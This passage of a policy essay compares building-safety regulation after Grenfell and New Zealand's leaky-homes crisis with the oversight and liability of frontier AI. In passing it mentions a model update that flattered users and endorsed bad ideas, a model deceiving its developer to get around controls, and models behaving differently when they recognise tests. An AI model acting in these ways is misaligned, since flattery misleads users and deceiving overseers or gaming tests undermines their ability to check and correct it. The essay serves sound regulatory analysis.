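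In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) approved 92% of the gateway 2 applications it decided, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). The median wait was 20 weeks for new towers and 32 weeks for cladding repairs, both still well over the legal limits. Construction had not yet started on about half of the homes in new-build projects that had cleared gateway 2. Some of those approvals were recent, but approval was clearly not the only thing delaying construction.

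The approval rate leaves out applications that never reach a decision. NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026), from a roofing trade body, reports 323 decisions between February and May 2026, 71% of them approvals. Another 298 applications were invalid or withdrawn. If those are included, about 37% of applications were approved.

A rising approval rate could mean better applications, clearer guidance or a more lenient regulator. Ministers want more homes, and Roe told the Lords that BSR had to be "an enabling regulator". He argued, reasonably, that overcrowded and badly converted housing also kills people. But BRE's staff had shown how advising customers can turn into helping them get a weak product approved. BSR can safely explain what evidence a wall needs, but it would risk repeating BRE's mistake if its staff began suggesting how to present inadequate evidence.

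A second team's review of a random sample of approved designs would help settle the question. Gateway 3, the final assessment, should eventually provide another check, but by November 2026 no new-build project that had passed gateway 2 had reached it.

Some of the strict rules were also poorly targeted. Propertymark's *Higher-risk building reforms aim to make safety processes more proportionate* (2026), from a property agents' body, explains that an owner can repair a broken fire alarm urgently but may need full gateway 2 approval to replace it. In July 2026 the government proposed widening the range of urgent work that can go ahead before BSR checks it. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by putting urgent fixes to a model's safeguards in the same queue as new models.

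### What owners wrote in their safety cases

The safety case report for an occupied tower is building regulation's closest equivalent to a requirement that an AI developer argue its model is safe. The tower's principal accountable person must prepare the report and keep it up to date. When BSR calls the building in for assessment, that person applies for a building assessment certificate and submits the report as part of the evidence.

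The official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, covers two dangers, structural failure and the spread of fire or smoke. The report should describe how each could happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. It should explain who assessed the risks, what method they used and why they were competent. For every recommended action, the owner has to say whether it is complete and, if not, when it will be or why nobody has acted on it. If information about the building is missing, the report should describe the attempts to find it.

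The owner also has to show that safety measures work. A report stating that staff inspect all 80 fire doors in a block every three months only describes a procedure. A better report would add that 14 doors failed to close at the last inspection, that contractors repaired 12 of them within a month, and that the other two have temporary closers until parts arrive. A reader could then judge whether the inspections find faults and whether anyone fixes them.

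Most early reports did not persuade BSR. By 29 August 2025 it had decided 346 applications and refused 268, or 77%. *Buildings*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Dixon, 2025), gives totals of 166 approvals and 448 refusals by 1 December, with 1,224 applications still waiting. BSR therefore refused about 67% of the cases it decided between those dates. Propertymark reports a refusal rate of 66% for 2026 up to July.

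These rates may not be typical of all towers, because BSR started with the tallest buildings and those with known risks. A refusal also does not mean that a building is about to burn or collapse. Apps reported in *What is going on with Building Assessment Certificates?* that BSR had made 170 decisions by July 2025 and found problems needing urgent action in five buildings. In one, the barriers meant to stop fire spreading between flats were very poor. The person responsible had no plan to repair them and refused to pay for a patrol to watch for fires until the fire service threatened to close the building.

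Andrew Saunders, a policy adviser at BSR, described the common faults to Apps. The reports ranged from two and a half to 732 pages, when 30 to 40 was about right. A few did not mention structural failure. Some owners assumed that the fire risk assessment they already had under another law was enough. Others submitted surveys without using them to judge the overall risk. Propertymark reports the same weakness a year later, with applicants showing that procedures existed but not that they controlled the danger.

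The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) had published guidance but no template, because it believed owners should make their own case. That may have been too much to ask of a volunteer-run residents' company, although a template would probably have led more owners to fill in every box without making a case. BSR has since published *Help to prepare safety case reports*, a compromise that works through common situations and suggests reasonable steps for each.

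Critics of safety cases expected firms to write weak arguments, and these refusals strongly support that prediction. They are also evidence against the prediction that regulators will approve weak arguments, at least in the early years of a new regulator when applicants cannot choose a different one.

### The regulator could not read them all

BSR had planned to assess every existing higher-risk building within five years. Its register listed 13,075 of them in August 2025. That autumn BSR was deciding about 87 cases a month. At that rate, assessing every building once would have taken more than 12 years, even if no refused owner tried again. The average decision cost £23,084, so assessing them all would have cost about £300 million.

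In July 2026 BSR stopped calling in every building by rota. Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026) attributes the change to feedback from owners, lenders and others. Until new arrangements are ready, BSR will concentrate on the applications it already has and call in others only where necessary. It then plans to start with organisations that run many towers, and to choose other buildings by sampling or because of warning signs. It will also give small residents' companies more time and help. Owners must still manage the risks and keep their reports current.

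There is a good argument for this. BSR had complained in 2025 that its powers made it deal with faults one building at a time. If a landlord with 50 towers has staff who do not understand structural risk, correcting the landlord makes more sense than refusing 50 reports in turn. But an owner who expects nobody to read the report has less reason to write a good one. The Property Institute, a body for managing agents, supported the principle but warned that it would work only if BSR had good enough information about risk to avoid missing dangerous buildings.

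An AI regulator would have far fewer cases to read, but BSR's experience suggests planning for most first attempts to fail.

### The Inquiry's recommendations

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry made 58 recommendations in its final report of September 2024. They included a single regulator for the whole construction industry, an urgent review of which buildings count as higher-risk, compulsory checks on the competence of fire risk assessors, and licences for the main contractors on higher-risk buildings. The government's reply, MHCLG's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), accepted 49 in full and nine in principle.

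The main disagreement was over product testing. The Inquiry wanted the new regulator to test and certify construction products itself, so that manufacturers could no longer choose their certifier. The government refused, saying this would create a new conflict of interest. A regulator might be slow to admit that a product it had certified was dangerous. But leaving the work with bodies that manufacturers pay preserves the conflict that the Inquiry blamed for the BBA's failures. In February 2026 the government proposed licensing every testing and certification body and discussed public test facilities. Licensing would help if the licensing authority scrutinised those bodies more closely than UKAS did.

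By 25 February 2026, MHCLG counted 12 of 61 recommendations as complete. The 61 include some left over from the Inquiry's first report. Only four of the 28 recommendations about the construction industry were complete. BSR had become a separate body in January, a first step towards the single regulator. It had reviewed the definition of a higher-risk building and left it unchanged. A consultation on the fire safety guidance, due in autumn 2025, had been delayed to summer 2026. The government expected to close 70% of the recommendations by the end of 2026, but several needed new laws.

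In October the government also appointed a permanent Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser (Designing Buildings, *Chief Construction and Scientific Adviser*, 2026). A new Building Safety Bill would put more pressure on owners to repair unsafe buildings, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expected some of the main practical causes of delay to remain.

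Developers of buildings outside the higher-risk regime can still choose between the council and a private inspector. Hackitt has chaired a panel on whether commercial interests should have any role in building control, and the government expected the panel's report during 2026.

Penalties are the least tested repair. The government is considering requiring a director of the main contractor to sign a statement that the company took all reasonable steps to make a finished building comply. Local regulators issued 124% more formal notices in 2025 than in 2024, but a notice orders an owner to act, and its effect depends on what happens to owners who ignore it. BSR has promised to publish figures on its own investigations and enforcement, which should show whether a builder who departs from an approved design is likely to be penalised.

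## How AI models differ from buildings in how they fail and who pays

Penalties and lawsuits come after the damage, but a regulator can correct a bad rule earlier if it notices and understands the first failures. Regulators in England and New Zealand had years of warnings about cladding and mostly failed to act on them.

### The warnings before Grenfell

In April 1991 a fire climbed the outside of Knowsley Heights, an 11-storey block in Merseyside, killing nobody. The block was a government-funded pilot scheme to test cladding as a way to insulate council towers. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 64* reports that the government and BRE were both monitoring it, and that the cladding was a reinforced plastic rated Class 0, the top rating. Officials therefore knew 26 years before Grenfell that fire could spread up a tower with top-rated cladding.

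| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Fire climbs Knowsley Heights | The 1992 guidance adds a caution about combustible cladding, which the 2006 edition drops |
| 1999 | Fire climbs Garnock Court, a Scottish tower, and kills one resident | A parliamentary committee asks for non-combustible cladding or full-scale tests; the guidance makes the test optional |
| 2001 | A wall with plastic-cored panels burns fiercely in a government-funded test | The department does not publish the result |
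| 2009 | Six people die in a fire at Lakanal House, London | A coroner asks for clearer guidance in 2013; the review is unfinished in 2017 |
| 2012–13 | Fires climb clad towers in France, Dubai and Chechnya | The guidance stays the same |

Each fire had some local explanation. Knowsley Heights had no fire barriers in the cavity behind its cladding, Scotland had its own building regulations, and the towers abroad followed foreign codes. But the 1991 fire and the 2001 test both came from projects the government had paid for. The government had that information and did not treat it as evidence against its own guidance.

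### Four years to reach a minister

Philip O'Sullivan, a surveyor at Prendos, gave one of the first warnings in New Zealand. The 2002 inquiry later used the company's home inspections. O'Sullivan's own account, *BIA's Involvement In The Leaky Building Issue* (Scoop, 2002), lists his attempts to interest the Building Industry Authority.

In March 1998 O'Sullivan wrote to ask for help with identifying decay and repairing rotting buildings. In April he invited the Authority to Auckland to see the problem, but got no reply. In October he offered to work through his Christmas break on a study of Prendos's records. An official supported the idea but told him to find an academic institution to do it. At an industry forum in May 2000, attended by the Authority's staff, he estimated the damage at $1 billion, and nobody challenged the figure. The study came out in May 2001.

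O'Sullivan was an interested party, because Prendos made money from surveying and repairing buildings, and he was writing to correct the Authority's version of events. But the government's own statement also shows a long delay. The minister, who heard about the leaks only in April 2002, accepted that any earlier information would have been "anecdotal rather than firm", according to Scoop. This excuse is weak because the Authority could have got firmer information by inspecting more houses. O'Sullivan wrote that the 2002 inquiry team spent two hours with him at two sites and told him the visits had changed their whole perception of the issue.

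The delay was expensive because builders got permission for about 37,000 more homes with monolithic cladding between O'Sullivan's first letter and the day the minister heard about the problem. This estimate uses figures from Hunn and colleagues, who reported about 22,500 new homes a year, 40.8% of them with monolithic cladding. Many of these homes stayed dry, but an official warning in 1998 could have changed how builders constructed the ones that leaked.

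### How soon AI failures come to light

AI developers have reporting deadlines that the building industry lacked. New York allows 72 hours, and California usually allows 15 days but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's Code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These duties would miss many early warnings. California's law generally counts an event as an incident only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. If thieves copied a model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until it led to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A definition this narrow would have excluded a fire like the one at Knowsley Heights, which hurt nobody.

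How quickly a problem with an AI model is discovered depends on who can see it, as two incidents from 2025 show. In April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Everyone who used the model could notice the flattery. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In mid-September Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Only Anthropic and the victims could have noticed the hacking. Anthropic investigated, told the victims, and informed the public on 13 November.

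A two-month delay is much shorter than a four-year one, but it could still last for most of the time before the next release, since Anthropic's most capable models came out about 11 weeks apart in 2026.

Repairs are also faster for AI, at least when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can change the model for every user at once. England was still replacing unsafe cladding more than eight years after the Grenfell Tower fire. But a developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

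The most worrying difference is that regulators may not have the chance to learn from an early AI failure. Buildings fail one at a time, so an attentive government can learn from the first fire and prevent deaths in other buildings. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare advanced AI with nuclear power. They worry that a model with harmful aims and access to critical infrastructure could cause widespread disruption before anyone could intervene.

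Most AI failures are much less severe than the worst harms AI could cause, and a regulator can learn from them as it could from small fires. Useful warnings of those worst harms would have to come from tests, failed attacks and misbehaviour that a developer stopped in time. Reporting laws should therefore cover these near misses.

### Who paid for the leaky homes

New Zealand's courts apply joint and several liability when more than one party has caused the same loss. Each party is liable for the whole loss, so a building's owner can collect all of it from any one of them, and that party can then try to recover the others' shares. Under the alternative, proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share.

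Suppose a leaky house costs NZ$300,000 to repair. A court finds the builder 60% responsible, and the designer and the council 20% each.

| Situation | Builder pays | Designer pays | Council pays | Owner bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay, under either rule | 180,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Builder is bankrupt, joint and several | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 |
| Builder and designer are bankrupt, joint and several | 0 | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
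| Builder is bankrupt, proportionate | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Builder and designer are bankrupt, proportionate | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 240,000 |

By the time owners discovered the rot, many builders and developers had closed their companies or disappeared. Councils can't close or disappear, and they can raise money through local property taxes, so they were often the only defendants left to sue.

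A 20% share is realistic for a council, according to MBIE's *Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*. The ministry's consultants estimated that negligence claims over building work cost councils about $1.1 billion between 2008 and 2018. About $332 million of this, or 30%, went towards the shares of absent parties. Councils were therefore right to complain about paying for other people's mistakes, but most of the cost seems to have come from their own share of the blame. Owners in the same cases still did not recover $458 million, about 10% of what they had claimed.

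In March 2010 the Court of Appeal confirmed that councils owed a duty of care to owners, whether or not they lived in the building. Councils faced very large bills, so the government offered to share the cost. According to Layton, the state and a participating council would each pay 25% of approved repairs. For the house in the example, each would pay $75,000 and the owner would pay the other $150,000. In return, the owner gave up the right to sue the state or that council over the leaks, but could still pursue the builder or designer. The state had also set up a claims service in 2002 and later a tribunal, where about 90% of claims settled, according to MBIE's *Weathertight homes*.

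No court had held the Building Industry Authority liable, although it had approved the certifiers and ignored O'Sullivan's letters. Taxpayers still paid for part of its failure. Layton saw this as part of a pattern, since the government had also rescued depositors in failed finance companies and homeowners after the Christchurch earthquakes. People who expect the government to cover any loss that seems too large have less reason to avoid risks.

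### How the insurers left

Private certifiers needed insurance that met the Authority's standards. Scoop's *Make Or Break Decision Expected From BIA* explains that the Authority would no longer renew certifiers' licences once insurers began excluding leaks from policies in 2002. Laxon and Young report that the Authority made A1 Certifiers close immediately that October, and that at least six certifiers and inspection firms had shut by early 2003.

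Insurers did not try very hard to tell good certifiers from bad ones. Laxon describes a certifier, McLaughlan, who had no relevant claims against her. Every insurer she tried, in New Zealand and overseas, turned her down because she had inspected many buildings of the leak-prone type. Professional policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, no matter when the work was done, so a new insurer would have taken on liability for her old inspections.

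That also meant owners lost protection for houses already built. By April 2004 most insurers had cancelled or heavily restricted their cover for leaks. Good Returns' *Leaky home insurance scare* (2004) warned that an owner who proved an inspector's negligence would have little chance of collecting anything.

The insurers reacted only once the leaks were a crisis, so their premiums gave no early warning. AI verifiers could lose their insurance just as suddenly after one large claim. The broad immunity from lawsuits in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would prevent this, but it would also remove one of a verifier's reasons to be careful.

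### New Zealand reconsiders its liability rule

New Zealand's Law Commission reviewed joint and several liability in 1998 and 2014 and recommended keeping it both times. It thought that a party that had helped cause the damage should bear the risk of the builder going bankrupt before a blameless owner did. In 2014 it also proposed capping councils' liability. MBIE later rejected the cap, partly because it found no concrete evidence that fear of lawsuits made councils too cautious.

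The government has now changed its mind. The New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* would introduce proportionate liability for defective building work, on the grounds that the current rule has made councils too cautious and other firms less accountable. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the announcements of the reform did not explain what had changed since 2014.

The bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026, and the public could comment until 15 November, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026). The committee's report is due on 29 December, according to New Zealand Parliament's progress page for the *Building Amendment Bill* (2026). If the bill passes, the new rule will take effect a year later and apply only to buildings that get consent after that, so it will not affect the old leaky homes.

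Owners would bear the share of any party that could not pay, so the bill would also make designers carry insurance. Most new homes and larger renovations would need a warranty lasting at least one year for general defects and ten for structural ones. Hesketh Henry's *Proportionate liability* (2026) points out that the bill does not define the "adequate level of cover" the warranty must provide. The government could suspend both requirements for up to two years at a time if insurers withdrew or raised their prices too much. People who built during a suspension might have neither the old rule nor the new insurance to protect them.

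The bill illustrates the new rule with a hypothetical fire in a high-rise block, caused by a combustible material. In this example, a court holds the fire engineer responsible for 39% of the loss, the council for 33%, the architect for 25% and the builder for 3%. The example leaves out the material's manufacturer, although manufacturers' dishonesty was a major reason Grenfell Tower had combustible cladding.

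### Who would pay for an AI disaster?

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a country's hospitals. The criminal probably has little money, and the small company whose app gave access to the model may not have much either. Under joint and several liability, a court that found the model's developer partly responsible could make it pay for the whole loss, as councils had to for leaky homes. Under proportionate liability, the victims would bear most of the loss if the court put most of the blame on the criminal.

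American courts could already hold an AI developer negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lacked it too.

The European Commission abandoned a planned AI liability directive in early 2025, but a separate EU directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

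Neither these rules nor the liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act can make a company pay more than it has. A developer worth $400 billion might have a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the developer can lose only $400 billion, so its expected loss is $4 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk would prevent four times its cost in expected damage, but a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

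Insurance would help with smaller harms. Insurers can price house fires because they see thousands every year and one fire rarely causes another. They may learn to do the same for common AI failures, such as leaked customer records. But they have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and every copy of a model has the same flaws, so the claims could all arrive at once. Leaky homes were a mild version of this problem, because thousands of houses had the same faulty wall.

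In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 partly solves this problem for nuclear power by capping liability for a reactor accident at the most insurance available to the industry. Victims should get that money quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues acknowledge, the cap does not limit the harm itself. They suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards, with a federal body certifying their practices.

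A liability cap would make the developer in the example even less cautious. If the law set the cap at $15 billion, the developer's expected loss would fall from $4 billion to $150 million. The bargain would make sense only if the certifying body was much tougher than UKAS or the BBA. Otherwise, the developer would be protected while the public still bore nearly all the risk.

Governments would probably pay for much of a large disaster, as New Zealand's government did for a much smaller one. This seriously weakens Dickinson's proposal to rely mostly on general law such as negligence, because the threat of a lawsuit is weakest where the possible damage is greatest. That weak deterrent makes a check before release more important for frontier AI than for houses. Governments could also charge developers a levy in advance, set higher for those with weaker safeguards, though officials would then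 have to judge the safeguards.

### Other differences

New Zealand's 69 councils handled about 70,000 building consents a year when Layton wrote. Those outside the big cities usually dealt with fewer than 1,000 each, so a small council could easily miss a pattern. One regulator reviewing 25 major AI releases a year could study every safety argument closely, which makes outcome-based rules more workable for AI than for buildings.

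But an AI regulator would also have fewer chances to discover its own mistakes. If councils wrongly approved 2% of 70,000 buildings in a year, there would be 1,400 bad buildings, and some would soon attract attention. A regulator that wrongly approved 2% of 25 AI releases a year would make one such mistake every two years on average, and it might not learn that its methods were poor until something terrible happened.

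AI safety cases mostly have to rely on worse tests than buildings do. The full-scale fire test for walls has a standard size, a standard fire and a pass mark, and manufacturers still misused it. AI developers have not agreed on comparable tests for most catastrophic risks, and they have to replace some existing tests because new models score too well. Good behaviour in tests is also harder to trust for AI models because their outputs sometimes state that they are being tested, whereas cladding burns the same way whether or not it is being tested.

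AI tests are easier to repeat than fire tests. A laboratory has to build an eight-metre wall and burn it, whereas a regulator with access to a model can ask it the same 1,000 questions again the next day. The regulator can also check whether the released model is the one it tested by comparing their digital fingerprints. Celotex could hide fire-resistant boards in its test wall because nobody made that kind of comparison. The comparison would be harder for the filters and other software around a model, which developers may change every week.

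Class 0 lasted more than 50 years in England, but an equally specific AI test could be useless within a year. That is a good reason to keep most AI rules broad. But fast change also makes it harder to learn from experience. Even the worst New Zealand houses took up to two years to rot, and a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. A regulator would have to collect evidence across successive models and ask the developer to show which earlier findings still apply to the newest one.
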